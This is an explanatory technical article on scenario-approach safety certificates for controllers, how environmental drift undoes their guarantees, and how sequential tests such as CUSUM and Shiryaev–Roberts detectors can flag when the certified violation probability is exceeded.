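# Detecting when environmental drift invalidates a deployed scenario certificate

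## What does a scenario certificate promise, and how does drift undo it?

A controller is the part of an automated system that turns measurements into actions, such as setting a drone's rotor speeds, a heating plant's valves or an artificial pancreas's insulin dose. Its designer must choose it before anyone has seen the gusts, cold spells or patients it will face. The scenario approach, a method from control engineering, provides a guarantee for that choice. The designer gathers a sample of situations, called scenarios, picks the best controller among those that handle every one of them, and applies a theorem that bounds the probability of failure in a situation outside the sample. The resulting guarantee is called a scenario certificate. Calafiore and Campi (2004) published one of the first such results in *Uncertain convex programs*. A survey by Campi, Carè and Garatti (2021), *The scenario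 approach*, lists later uses in vehicle control, power grids and drug dosing.

The theorem assumes that new situations come from the same probability distribution as the sampled ones, which nobody can enforce once the controller is in service. Drift is any change in that distribution after certification, such as when roads ice over or bearings wear. The certificate doesn't change to reflect drift, so operators need a way to detect from the running controller's record that the guarantee no longer holds. To do that, they need to know exactly what the certificate guaranteed.

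### The scenario programme

Here x is the list of d numbers that the designer can tune, such as feedback gains, and δ is one scenario. In the running example, d is 10 and a scenario is all the disturbances in one episode of operation, such as one flight or one working day. Each scenario covers an episode rather than an instant because the theory requires independent scenarios, and successive instants of one flight are strongly dependent. Campi and colleagues recommend cutting a long trajectory into independent episodes as one remedy.

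With N scenarios in hand, the designer solves the scenario programme:

minimise c(x) subject to f(x, δᵢ) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, N

Here c is the quantity to minimize, such as energy use, and f is positive whenever the controller with parameters x breaks its constraint in scenario δ. The solution, x\*, is the controller with the lowest c that passes all N scenarios. Its violation probability V is the probability that it breaks the constraint in a new scenario. Computing V directly would require knowing the distribution P that the scenarios come from, but the theory assumes only that P exists.

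A controller fixed before anyone sees the data is unlikely to pass many independent scenarios if its V is large. If V exceeds some level ε, the controller passes each scenario with probability below 1 − ε, so it passes all N with probability below (1 − ε)ᴺ. The proof sketch in *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) also uses this step. For ε = 0.05 and N = 953, the bound is about 6 × 10⁻²². But the designer chose x\* after seeing the scenarios, precisely because it passed them, so a bound for x\* must account for that selection.

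In convex problems the payment is modest. A problem is convex, roughly, when the allowed parameter values form a region without dents and the cost has a single basin. Garatti and Campi (2019), in *Risk and complexity in scenario optimization*, define a support constraint as one whose removal changes the solution, and in a convex problem with d parameters at most d of the N scenarios can supply one. However large the sample, only a handful of scenarios pin the controller down. From this fact Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, derived the central bound:

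Pr[V(x\*) > ε] ≤ Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, …, d − 1

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. The right-hand side is the probability of fewer than d heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. For "fully supported" problems, which have exactly d support constraints with probability one, the two sides are equal, so tightening the bound requires knowing more about the problem.

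The designer wants the right-hand side to be at most a small number β. A simple sufficient condition is

N ≥ (2/ε)(d + ln(1/β)).

*Safe Output Feedback Improvement with Baselines* (2024) applies this formula to controller tuning, where d is the number of controller parameters, and solves its design problem with 1,523 sampled models of the plant. The running example uses ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶. Since ln(10⁶) is 13.82, the formula gives 40 × 23.82 = 952.6, which rounds up to 953 scenarios.

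The example needs fewer than 953 scenarios. Summing the tail directly shows that 643 are enough, and one of the sharper explicit formulas in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (Alamo, Tempo, Luque and colleagues, 2013) gives 722. At the same β, 953 scenarios support a risk level of about 0.034. The difference between 0.034 and 0.05 is a small reserve that matters when the distribution changes.

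Convexity is a strong assumption, and a neural-network controller does not satisfy it. Later work replaces the number of parameters with the number of scenarios that suffice to reproduce the decision, known as its compression size. *Compression, Generalization and Learning* (Campi and Garatti, 2023) bounds the risk of a learned model from this size and applies the result to support vector machines without assuming anything about the data distribution. *Improved Compression-Based PAC Bounds for General Scenario Decision Making* (Berger, 2025) gives a bound for any decision rule whose compression size never exceeds d, provided that the rule ignores the order of the scenarios and keeps its decision when a new scenario agrees with it. In the running example, this bound on the probability that V exceeds 0.05 is about 10⁻¹⁰, compared with 4 × 10⁻¹² for the convex bound. An older compression bound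 is above one and therefore useless here. So 953 scenarios also certify a non-convex controller at β = 10⁻⁶, if ten of them are always enough to reconstruct it. This condition is restrictive, because many learning algorithms have no useful compression as they stand.

### Two small probabilities

The risk level ε is the largest violation probability that the certificate allows during operation. At V = 0.05, an operator who runs 1,000 episodes should expect about 50 violations, and the certificate would still be true. The confidence parameter β limits the probability that the design sample misleads the designer. The 953 scenarios might by chance have been so mild that the designer chose and certified a controller with V above 0.05. The probability of such a draw is at most one in a million.

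Once the designer has drawn the sample and fixed the controller, V is a number that either exceeds 0.05 or does not. The confidence parameter β bounds only the chance that the certificate was false from the start, so even a tiny β does not protect against later drift.

Reducing β takes far fewer extra samples than reducing ε. Cutting β a thousandfold, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹, raises the formula's sample size from 953 to 1,229, while halving ε raises it to 1,906. A designer can therefore make β small enough to try several designs on the same data. Campi and colleagues point out that choosing among M solutions after seeing the results raises the failure probability to at most Mβ, so with β at 10⁻⁶, even a hundred candidate designs would leave it at most one in ten thousand.

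### Where the proof needs an unchanged distribution

A typical certified controller is much safer than its certificate requires. Averaged over all possible design samples, V is at most d/(N + 1), which in the running example is 10/954, or about 0.0105. The short argument for this bound shows exactly where drift undermines the guarantee.

If a new scenario is added to the 953 design scenarios and x\* violates its constraint, solving the programme again with all 954 must give a different controller. The new scenario therefore supplies a support constraint of the larger problem, which has at most 10 support constraints. Because all 954 scenarios are independent draws from one distribution, the new one is no more likely than any other to supply one of them, so the probability that x\* violates its constraint is at most 10 in 954. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan,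 Romao and Margellos, 2025) derives the same bound for fully supported problems using conformal prediction, a related technique that ranks a new data point among old ones.

Now suppose the new scenario comes from a different distribution Q. It may be a storm, for example, when the other 953 were breezes. It no longer has the same chance as the others of landing among the 10, so the argument fails because it relies on that symmetry. The derivation by O'Sullivan and colleagues fails for the same reason at the step where they merge an average over the old scenarios and an average over the new one into a single average over N + 1 draws from P.

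The high-confidence bound has the same weakness. For each scenario that did not help determine the controller but that it still passes, Berger multiplies in a factor of at most 1 − ε. This factor is correct only if V is defined under the distribution that produced those scenarios. The proof therefore bounds V under P but not under Q.

The literature calls these results distribution-free, which can mislead. The bound holds for every distribution, as long as the rule is designed and used under the same one. Campi and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem in which a three-parameter rule predicts the severity of a disease from a simple test. They drew 100 simulated patients, computed the rule, and recorded its violation probability V. They did this 1,000 times, and V never exceeded 0.11. When they repeated the experiment with a different population, V followed exactly the same distribution.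 But they fitted the new rules to patients from the new population, and the bound would not have applied to a rule carried over from the first.

Drift can therefore undo a certificate in two ways. Any drift, however slight, invalidates the certificate's proof. Drift is harmful if it also makes the certificate's claim false by raising V above ε. Otherwise, it is benign. For example, if the winds over a drone's route grow calmer, the proof no longer holds, but the drone is safer than before. A monitor can look for any drift or only for harmful drift, so an alarm may indicate either that the proof no longer holds or that the claim is now false.

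### How far drift can push the violation probability

Some arithmetic connects the size of a drift to its worst possible effect. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. "The controller breaks its constraint" is one such event, so

V after drift ≤ V before drift + total variation distance.

For example, a drone might fly in calm air, gusts or storms, with a controller that fails only in storms. The table shows the weather at design time and three ways it might change.

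| Weather | Calm | Gusts | Storm | Distance from design | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At design | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| More gusts | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| More of both | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| More storms | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

The bound is 0.01 + 0.06 = 0.07 for all three changes. Each change voids the proof, but with ε = 0.05 only the last makes the claim false. The distance measures how much probability has moved and does not depend on where it went, so the bound is often pessimistic and cannot be improved from the distance alone.

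A designer who fears drift can certify to a stricter level in advance. The running example already has a small reserve of this kind, as noted above. The 953 scenarios support 0.034, so the claim V ≤ 0.05 survives any drift of total variation distance up to 0.016. Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024), in *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*, show how easily drift can exceed such a reserve. They took 25 normal distributions, with means between −1 and 1 and standard deviations between 1 and 2, and asked how strict the design level must be for a risk level of 0.01 to hold under all of them. The smallest total variation ball around a single design distribution that covers all 25 has radius 0.24. This is larger than the 0.01 risk level, so a designer would have to rule out violations altogether.

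Their own measure, the largest factor by which drift can multiply the probability of any event, does better. V after drift is at most this factor times V before. For the 25 distributions the factor is 2.05, which leaves a workable design level of 0.0049. The running example's reserve would absorb a factor of just under 1.5. The multiplicative bound suits small risk levels because it shrinks with them. But if drift brings situations that were impossible under the design distribution, such as a new kind of obstacle on the route, the factor is infinite and the bound no longer limits the risk.

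Both bounds require the total variation distance between P and Q, which operators rarely know. Engineers use the scenario approach largely because they cannot write down P, and they know Q only through the few episodes since the change, if there was one. They cannot estimate the distance from raw samples without further assumptions. Two finite samples of continuous disturbances share no point, so the distance between them comes out as one even when nothing has changed. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reviews robust variants of conformal prediction whose guarantees also assume that the old and new distributions are close. In practice, the designer assumes a distance beforehand, and that assumption then needs monitoring. Campi and colleagues count varying distributions among the structural limitations of scenario theory.

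### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

How hard drift is to detect depends partly on how the distribution changes over time. Sudden drift begins at a definite time. For example, a workshop fits a car with a different make of tyre, and from the next drive on, the stability controller operates at grip levels that its design scenarios did not contain. If V jumps from 0.01 to 0.10, the certificate is false from then on, and every episode before the alarm runs at the higher risk.

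Gradual drift has no such date. As a robot arm's bearings wear, friction rises a little with each shift, but consecutive shifts don't differ noticeably. Suppose V starts at 0.0105 and climbs by 0.0001 per episode. The proof no longer holds after the first episode, but the claim stays true for nearly 400 more. An operator who withdrew the controller at the first trace of wear would lose those episodes and have to collect new scenarios earlier than necessary.

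Drift can be recurring. A building's temperature controller, for example, faces different weather and habits in January and July, and the pattern repeats each year. Sampling design scenarios from the whole year certifies an average over the seasons. If V is 0.16 in winter and 0.01 in each of the other three seasons, the yearly figure is 0.0475. The certificate then holds for a day picked at random from the year, but not for any winter day. Campi and colleagues suggest removing seasonal trends from the data, or treating the distribution as constant only over short windows. The second approach requires a separate certificate for each season.

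The controller can also cause drift. For example, a routing system that sends cars down a side street changes the traffic on that street. *Performative Scenario Optimization* studies problems of this type, in which the distribution of scenarios depends on the decision. In these problems, deploying the controller can void the proof on the first day, even if nothing else in the environment has changed.

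## What exactly should the monitor test?

A monitor for a scenario certificate is a statistical test that the operator repeats as episodes accumulate. Every such test starts from a null hypothesis, a statement that the operator assumes until the record makes it implausible. The false-alarm probability α bounds the chance that the monitor ever raises an alarm while that statement is true. What an alarm shows therefore depends on which null hypothesis the designer chose. Three choices suit a certificate:

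- Unchanged distribution: new scenarios still come from the design distribution P.
- True claim: the violation probability V is at most ε.
- No deterioration: V is no higher than it was at certification.

The drone that fails only in storms shows how they differ. The table marks the cases where each null hypothesis is false and its monitor should therefore raise an alarm. The last row adds a drone whose design sample happened to be too mild.

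| What happened | V now | Unchanged distribution | True claim | No deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.01 | – | – | – |
| More gusts | 0.01 | alarm | – | – |
| More of both | 0.04 | alarm | – | alarm |
| More storms | 0.07 | alarm | alarm | alarm |
| Nothing, but an unlucky design sample | 0.06 | – | alarm | – |

The contentious case is V = 0.04, where the violation probability has risen fourfold but is still below the 0.05 that the certificate allows. A monitor that tests the certificate's claim should not raise an alarm here, but one that tests for deterioration should.

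### The case for each choice

Testing whether the distribution has changed matches the proof, which no longer holds after any drift. The test can also use every disturbance that the sensors record, so it doesn't have to wait for the controller to fail. However, it also raises alarms about harmless changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) showed this in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, using a simulated classification problem in which the share of one class drifted upwards. A rise from 0.10 to 0.45 left the classifier's error acceptable, while a rise from 0.50 to 0.85 made it much worse. A test of whether the data still looked like independent draws from one distribution behaved much the same in both cases.

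The same test missed a large shift when it happened before monitoring began, because all the data then came from the new distribution. Any monitor that only compares operating episodes with one another will also miss a change between design and first use.

The absence of an alarm does not show that V is unchanged either. For a fixed controller, the distribution of scenarios determines V, but sensors record only part of each scenario. A heating plant may log the outdoor temperature but not the fouling in its pipes. *Available Guardrails* (2026) describes the equivalent problem in certifying classifiers that may decline to answer. When the same inputs start to lead to different outcomes, the inputs contain no information for correcting the certificate. Within 2,000 probes, monitoring detected only 11.3% of a 2.5% shift of this kind.

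Directly testing the claim V ≤ ε avoids alarms about harmless drift, and the certificate already supplies the threshold. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that their method works with an absolute threshold, and Timans, Verma and colleagues build their monitor around one in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025). This test suits an operator who has accepted the risk level and for whom each interruption is expensive, such as a manufacturer who must stop a production line. Its weakness is that a controller that starts with V at 0.01 can lose most of its safety margin unnoticed, and by the time an alarm is justified, no margin is left in which to prepare a replacement.

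A test for deterioration can use that margin. Podkopaev and Ramdas test the null hypothesis that the risk in operation exceeds the original risk by no more than a chosen tolerance. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use the same form of hypothesis in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. Both papers call any larger increase harmful, but here drift is harmful only if it raises V above ε. An absolute tolerance can be too loose when probabilities are small. Podkopaev and Ramdas treat a 5% drop in accuracy as significant in their simulations, but the same tolerance would let V rise from 0.01 to 0.06, past the certificate's limit. Their relative version, which limits the factor by which risk may grow, suits certificates better.

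A test for deterioration needs a baseline, but the certificate gives only an upper bound on V, not an estimate. The design scenarios cannot supply an estimate either, because the designer chose the controller for passing them all. Without another baseline, the test can only check whether V exceeds the certified bound, which is 0.05 in the running example, or 0.034 by the sharper calculation. A rise from 0.01 to 0.04 would then be impossible to establish against the first bound and hard to establish against the second.

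A useful baseline therefore requires fresh validation episodes before deployment. If the controller fails in 10 of 1,000, the exact binomial upper bound on V at 97.5% confidence is 0.018, and a later rise to 0.04 would be clearly above it. Hoeffding's inequality, which does not account for how rare violations are, gives 0.053 from the same data, which is already above ε. Podkopaev and Ramdas likewise found that bounds that adapt to the variance were much tighter and detected shifts with fewer samples.

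### What the confidence parameter adds

Suppose that nothing drifts and the operator monitors the claim V ≤ ε. With probability at most β, the design sample misled the designer. In that case V exceeds ε from the first episode and an alarm is correct. Otherwise the null hypothesis is true, and the monitor ever raises an alarm with probability at most α. Adding the two gives

Pr[an alarm at any time, although nothing has drifted] ≤ α + β.

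With α at 0.01 and β at one in a million, the bound is 0.010001, so β adds almost nothing in the running example. A test for deterioration involves a similar sum because the baseline estimate can be wrong, but there the extra term can be substantial. Podkopaev and Ramdas typically allot half of the total error probability to the bound on the original risk and half to the bound on the current risk.

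An alarm from a monitor of the claim is evidence that the certificate is invalid, but it does not by itself show that the environment has changed, as the drone with the unlucky design sample illustrates. A β of one in a million makes an unlucky sample an implausible explanation, but only if the scenarios were drawn independently from P. The designer may instead have drawn them from a simulator that never matched the real plant, or cut strongly dependent scenarios out of one long recording. In either case, β does not bound the probability that V exceeded ε from the first day.

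Running the same controller on fresh scenarios from the original source can help tell these explanations apart. If it also fails on clearly more than a fraction ε of those scenarios, the certificate was false before deployment. Otherwise, the likely explanation is drift or a simulator that was wrong from the start.

### Episodes or time steps

The certificate concerns whole episodes, so the monitor should count violations per episode rather than per time step. Counting per step seems to offer far more data, since a controller may act a hundred times a second, but the two rates can differ greatly. If each of the 100 time steps in a flight independently breaks the constraint with probability 0.001, the flight contains a violation with probability 0.095. V is then nearly twice ε, even though the per-step rate is only a fiftieth of ε.

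Feedback adds a further problem, because each action affects the state in which the next step begins. Imagine a drone that is either steady or swinging. In a steady step it breaks its constraint with probability 0.01, and in a swinging step with probability 0.30. It starts to swing after one steady step in 45, on average, and steadies itself after one swinging step in five. It therefore swings for a tenth of the time, and its long-run violation rate per step is

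0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.039.

The average violation probability is below the limit of 0.05, but the probability in any step when the drone is swinging is 0.30, so violations come in bunches. If steps were independent with a violation probability of 0.05, the probability of three or more violations in five successive steps would be 0.0012. In five swinging steps, it is 0.16. A monitor that treats steps as independent will count such bunches as strong evidence that the limit has been exceeded, so α no longer bounds its probability of a false alarm.

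Timans and colleagues test the null hypothesis that the expected loss, given everything observed so far, is at most ε at every step. For the swinging drone's time steps, this hypothesis is false whenever we can tell from the record that the drone is swinging, even though its average rate is acceptable. An alarm would then be right to reject the hypothesis, but it would not be evidence that the drone's average rate is too high.

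Whole episodes are the safer unit to test. If each flight starts afresh and its disturbances are independent of those in earlier flights, past flights give no information about the next one, so before any drift the conditional probability of a violation and the average probability both equal V. Independence between episodes is still an assumption, though. Flights on the same gusty afternoon share their weather, and wear carries over from each flight to the next. Spacing out the monitored flights reduces the dependence caused by weather, but not the dependence caused by wear.

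Once V can vary, the designer must also decide whether to test that V is at most ε in every episode or only on average since deployment. Podkopaev and Ramdas test the running average when the distribution may keep changing, as do Zhang and colleagues. A long run of low V can then hide a recent rise. If ε is 0.05 and V jumps to 0.10 after 1,000 episodes at 0.01, the running average takes another 800 episodes to reach ε, and any alarm before then counts as false. The null hypothesis of Timans and colleagues, applied to episodes, becomes false at the first episode after the jump. It fits a certificate better, because a certificate is a guarantee about the next episode.

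### Violations missing from the record

All of this assumes that the operator learns whether each episode contained a violation. Many systems include a backup controller that takes over when the state nears a limit. If V rises to 0.10 and the backup prevents nine violations in ten, the logged rate is 0.01. That rate describes the two controllers together, but the certificate covers only the primary one.

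The operator can instead count every takeover as a violation. This overcounts, because the main controller might sometimes have recovered on its own. The comparison with ε is therefore fair only if the designer also counted takeovers as violations when computing the certificate.

The log misses other violations because no sensor measures the constraint, or because the system misinterprets the sensor data. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a robotaxi's perception software misclassified a situation in San Francisco. The car began to pull over instead of staying where it was, and dragged a pedestrian. A violation log built from the same perception output could easily have missed the event.

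Random audits offer a remedy. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) applies them to power grids, where operators want to know whether losing any single component would overload the rest. A fast approximate model screens the cases, and a full power-flow calculation checks a random sample in every control window. Because the guarantee depends only on the audit being random, it holds under any conditions in the window, including those caused by the controller's own actions.

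For a drone, the equivalent would be an external tracking system that checks randomly chosen flights, since checking only suspicious ones would distort the rate. Auditing one flight in ten gives the monitor one reliable observation for every ten flights.

Zhang and colleagues show how to get more from a small audit. Suppose that an onboard estimator flags violations in 2% of 900 unaudited flights. In 100 audited flights, the same estimator flags three violations and the audit finds five. In its simplest form, their estimate of V is

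0.02 + (0.05 − 0.03) = 0.04.

The bracketed term corrects for the estimator's average error, so the result is unbiased even if the estimator is poor, provided that the audited and unaudited flights come from the same distribution. A better estimator makes the result more precise, which allows an earlier alarm at the same guaranteed false-alarm probability.

Monitoring without any true outcomes requires stronger assumptions. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a monitor that provably flags deteriorating performance, but only under conditions on the shift and on how inputs relate to true outcomes. Zhang and colleagues object that the calibration assumptions behind earlier label-free monitors are difficult to validate. This objection is especially important for a scenario certificate because the certificate itself makes so few assumptions.

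Late reports are easier to handle. The procedure of Podkopaev and Ramdas accepts outcomes in delayed batches, so lateness alone only slows the monitor. The problem arises when the delay depends on the outcome. Suppose crews report violations the same day, but the operator confirms clean flights only at the end of the month. Until then, every report on file is a violation, whatever V is. To avoid this, the operator can fix a reporting period in advance, wait until each flight's period has ended before entering it, and enter flights in the order they took place.

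### An early version on real robots

Farid, Veer, Pachisia and colleagues (2021) proposed an early form of certificate monitoring in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*. They trained a control policy with a proven bound on its expected cost and treated worse performance in operation as evidence that the environment had changed. The journal version appeared in 2025.

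Their bound comes from PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of learning theory that bounds the performance of randomly drawn policies. The designer chooses a probability distribution over policies before seeing the data, adjusts it by training on m sampled environments, and draws one policy from the result. The cost of a run lies between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's expected cost in a new environment is at most

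C̄ = average training cost + √[(D + ln(2√m / (δ/2)³)) / 2m].

In this formula, δ is a confidence parameter, not a scenario, and D measures how far training moved the distribution over policies from its starting point. A larger D gives a looser bound. If the cost is 1 for failure and 0 for success, the expected cost is the violation probability. C̄ then corresponds to ε, and δ corresponds to β.

The null hypothesis is that the expected cost is no higher than in training. Because the exact training cost is unknown, the tests compare new results with C̄. The unit of observation is a whole run in one environment. After n runs with average cost C′, one test raises an alarm if C′ exceeds C̄ and exp(−2n(C′ − C̄)²), an upper bound on the p-value, is at most a chosen level such as 0.05. The other raises an alarm if

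C′ − √(ln(1/δ′) / 2n) > C̄,

where δ′ is the error probability allowed for the new runs. Its false-alarm probability is at most δ + δ′, the same sum as α + β.

In the first experiment, a robot arm learned to grasp 500 simulated mugs, with C̄ at 0.1 and δ at 0.01. For ten new trials and a total false-alarm probability of 5%, the formulas give an alarm threshold of five failures for the p-value test and six for the interval test. Farid and colleagues then widened the square in which the mugs could stand from the 10 cm used in training. The tests raised alarms at 40 and 50 cm in simulation, and at 50 cm on the real arm. When bowls replaced the mugs, the tests needed four trials to raise an alarm in simulation and three on the real arm. Mugs from the training distribution raised no alarm.

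The second experiment used a drone that picked its manoeuvres from a depth image. Its cost was higher the closer it passed to an obstacle. The experiment provides good evidence against a monitor that flags every change in the environment. In one simulated setting, the drone faced four obstacles instead of the nine used in training, and its expected cost fell slightly. Two standard detectors of unusual inputs, which look only at the policy network's outputs, flagged 100% and 98.6% of the ten-run batches, while the cost-based tests flagged 0.1%. However, the standard detectors flagged more batches than the cost-based tests when the cost had risen only a little.

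Farid and colleagues also flew the real drone in wind from a fan, with wind speeds of up to about 5 m/s. The cost-based tests raised an alarm at full wind. A detector that relied on the policy's outputs could not have noticed the wind, because it does not show in the depth image. Ten flights through narrower gaps were inconclusive, since the bound on the p-value was 0.19, too high for an alarm.

The method allows for such cases with a reversed pair of tests, which can establish that the new environments are no worse than the training ones, and with a verdict of "unknown" when neither side has enough evidence. When an ordinary monitor raises no alarm, the result is also only "unknown".

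Both tests rely on Hoeffding's inequality, which is weak for rare violations, and this limitation matters for certificates. With a bound of 0.05, 100 flights and δ′ at 0.01, the interval test needs 21 violations to raise an alarm, while an exact binomial test needs 12.

The other limitation is that the guarantee covers only one test, on a number of runs fixed in advance. In the bowl experiment, Farid and colleagues recomputed the results after every grasp and reported how soon they crossed the threshold. The 5% bound does not cover these repeated checks. Using separate batches does not solve the problem. With δ′ at 0.04, the guarantee allows up to a 0.56 probability of at least one false alarm in twenty independent batches, even if C̄ is valid. If a shift occurs halfway through a batch, the batch also mixes good runs with bad ones, which delays the alarm. Farid and colleagues left to future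 work the extension to environments that arrive one at a time, which calls for tests that remain valid however often the results are checked.

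## How does a CUSUM detector turn violations into an alarm?

A certificate monitor receives one episode at a time and must detect a change that occurs at an unknown time. E. S. Page published the cumulative sum (CUSUM) detector for this problem in 1954, and others later adapted it to yes-or-no outcomes. *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026) credits Reynolds and Stoumbos with the choice of thresholds, and Steiner and colleagues with the first major field use, which tracked whether the death rate among a surgeon's patients had risen above an acceptable baseline. Patients, like episodes, arrive one at a time, and each either counts as a failure or does not.

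### The recursion

The detector compares two explanations of the record. In one, V has been equal to ε all along. In the other, V jumped from ε to a higher rate q at some episode. The designer picks q, and the running example uses 0.15. A violation is then 0.15/0.05 = 3 times as probable after the jump as before it, and a clean episode is 0.85/0.95 = 0.895 times as probable. Multiplying these factors over a stretch of episodes gives the likelihood ratio for that stretch. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, with one increment per episode:

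- violation: ln(q/ε) = ln 3 = 1.099
- clean episode: ln((1 − q)/(1 − ε)) = −0.111

If the operator knew when the jump might have happened, it would be enough to add up the increments since that date. Without a date, the detector takes the largest of the sums over all possible starting points. This sounds laborious, but every one of those sums gains the same new increment after each episode, so one number is enough:

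S ← max(0, S + increment), starting from S = 0.

The detector raises an alarm when S reaches ln A, where A is the average run length the designer wants to guarantee. For A = 10,000, the threshold is 9.21. The table shows S over an invented record of 16 flights.

| Episode | Outcome | Increment | S afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clean | −0.111 | 0 (reset) |
| 2 | violation | +1.099 | 1.099 |
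| 3–11 | nine clean | −1.001 | 0.098 |
| 12 | clean | −0.111 | 0 (reset) |
| 13 | violation | +1.099 | 1.099 |
| 14 | clean | −0.111 | 0.987 |
| 15 | violation | +1.099 | 2.086 |
| 16 | violation | +1.099 | 3.185 |

Ten clean flights cancel one violation. The three violations at the end bring S about a third of the way to the threshold. Even with no clean flights in between, it would take nine violations to trigger an alarm.

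The reset at zero matters more than this short record suggests. Without it, S would fall by 0.051 per episode on average while V is 0.05, and after 1,000 episodes it would stand near −51. If V then jumped to 0.15, S would take some 850 episodes to reach the threshold instead of 131. Good behaviour before a change is not evidence of how the controller behaves after it. When S returns to zero, the record fits q no better than ε from any past starting point, so the detector can drop everything before that moment.

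### Why the threshold is ln A

While V equals 0.05, the average factor per episode is 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 0.895 = 1. The likelihood ratio is the product of these factors, so it starts at 1 and stays at 1 on average, which gives it at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever reaching 10,000. *Sequential change-point detection* (Wang and Xie, 2022) derives the guarantee from this fact. Each return to zero starts a new attempt to reach the threshold. Reaching it takes at least 10,000 attempts on average, and each attempt lasts at least one episode, so the average run length is at least A.

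The bound is loose because attempts last about two episodes on average and those that succeed usually overshoot the threshold. Accounting for both with renewal theory, as Wang and Xie do, gives a run length of about 300,000 in the running example. A designer who wants only 10,000 could lower the threshold to about 5.8 and shorten the delay by almost 50 episodes. Ross, Tasoulis and Adams (2012) point out in *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* that such tuning cannot hit its target exactly, because S can take only certain values when the data are yes-or-no. They aimed for a run length of 500 and mostly obtained between 500 and 600. The calculations below keep the threshold at 9.21.

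A guarantee on the average run length is weaker than one on the false-alarm probability α. Even if V stays at 0.05 forever, a CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm. The waiting time is roughly exponential (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021, *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*), so with a true average of 10,000 episodes, the chance of a false alarm within the first 1,000 is almost 10%.

### How long the alarm takes

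After the jump, violations arrive at rate q and S climbs. Its average gain per episode is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two rates, a measure of how quickly data from one distribution build up evidence against another:

D(q‖ε) = q ln(q/ε) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − ε))

For 0.15 against 0.05 this is 0.165 − 0.095 = 0.0703. Dividing the height of the threshold by the average gain gives the first-order delay:

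ln A / D(q‖ε) = 9.21 / 0.0703 ≈ 131 episodes, with about 20 violations.

The formula's relative error approaches zero as A grows. The formula leaves out the resets, which shorten the delay, and the overshoot, which lengthens it. With both included, the expected delay in the running example is about 124 episodes.

Whether another detector could do better depends on how one measures delay, since no detector with a given run length is the fastest for every possible date of change. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) describes the measure that Gary Lorden introduced in 1971. For each possible date of change, Lorden's measure uses the expected number of further observations until the alarm, given the earlier record that makes this number largest. The worst-case delay is the largest of these expectations across all dates. For CUSUM, the worst earlier record is one that leaves S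 at zero, which is also where S starts, so the worst-case delay equals the expected delay after a change at the beginning.

Lorden proved that, as A grows, no detector with an average run length of at least A can have a worst-case delay smaller than ln A / D(q‖ε) to first order, and that CUSUM attains this limit. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that, for any average run length and not only large ones, a CUSUM whose threshold gives exactly that run length has the smallest possible worst-case delay. Both results assume that the designer knows both rates and that episodes are independent. Xie and colleagues also call Lorden's measure of delay pessimistic, because it assumes the least helpful record before the change. Moshe Pollak's alternative averages over the possible records instead.

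### The Shiryaev–Roberts alternative

CUSUM keeps the best starting point. The Shiryaev–Roberts detector adds up the likelihood ratios for all of them. Its statistic R starts at zero and follows the rule

R ← (1 + R) × factor,

where the factor is 3 after a violation and 0.895 after a clean episode. The alarm comes when R reaches A. For the 16 flights in the table, R ends at 227. The corresponding CUSUM figure is e to the power 3.185, or 24.

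*Quickest Change Detection with Mismatched Post-Change Models* (Wu and Yang, 2016) proves the guarantee. While V equals ε, the factor averages 1, so R grows by one per episode on average and its expected value after n episodes is n. Likewise, the expected value of R at the alarm equals the expected number of episodes until then. R is at least A at the alarm, so that expected number must also be at least A. R is never smaller than the largest of the ratios it sums, so at the same threshold CUSUM cannot raise an alarm earlier than the detector that uses R, and the proof covers both detectors.

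A fair comparison of how quickly CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts detect a change must give both the same actual run length. In Bartroff and Tartakovsky's numerical comparison, CUSUM was faster for changes soon after the start and Shiryaev–Roberts was faster for changes much later. This favours Shiryaev–Roberts for detecting wear in a long-serving controller and CUSUM for detecting a fault in the first weeks of service.

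### If V starts below ε

The derivation assumes that V equals ε before the drift, but a typical certified controller starts with V at about 0.01 or lower. With fewer violations, S rises less often, so false alarms are rarer than the designed rate.

At V = 0.01, the average factor per episode is 0.916 instead of 1. Raising each factor to the power 3.09 brings the average back to 1, so the earlier argument gives a run length of at least A to the power 3.09, or about two trillion episodes.

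*Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (Unnikrishnan, Veeravalli and Meyn, 2009) treats the general problem, in which the designer knows only a class of possible distributions before the change and another class after it. Under a condition on the classes, it is enough to design the detector for the "least favourable" pair, the one hardest to tell apart. For a certificate, the classes are V ≤ ε and V ≥ q and the hardest pair is ε and q, so the CUSUM above is already the robust detector. *Non-Parametric Quickest Mean Change Detection* (2021) notes that this optimality still holds when the distributions vary over time within their classes, so V may vary below 0.05 before the change and above 0.15 after it.

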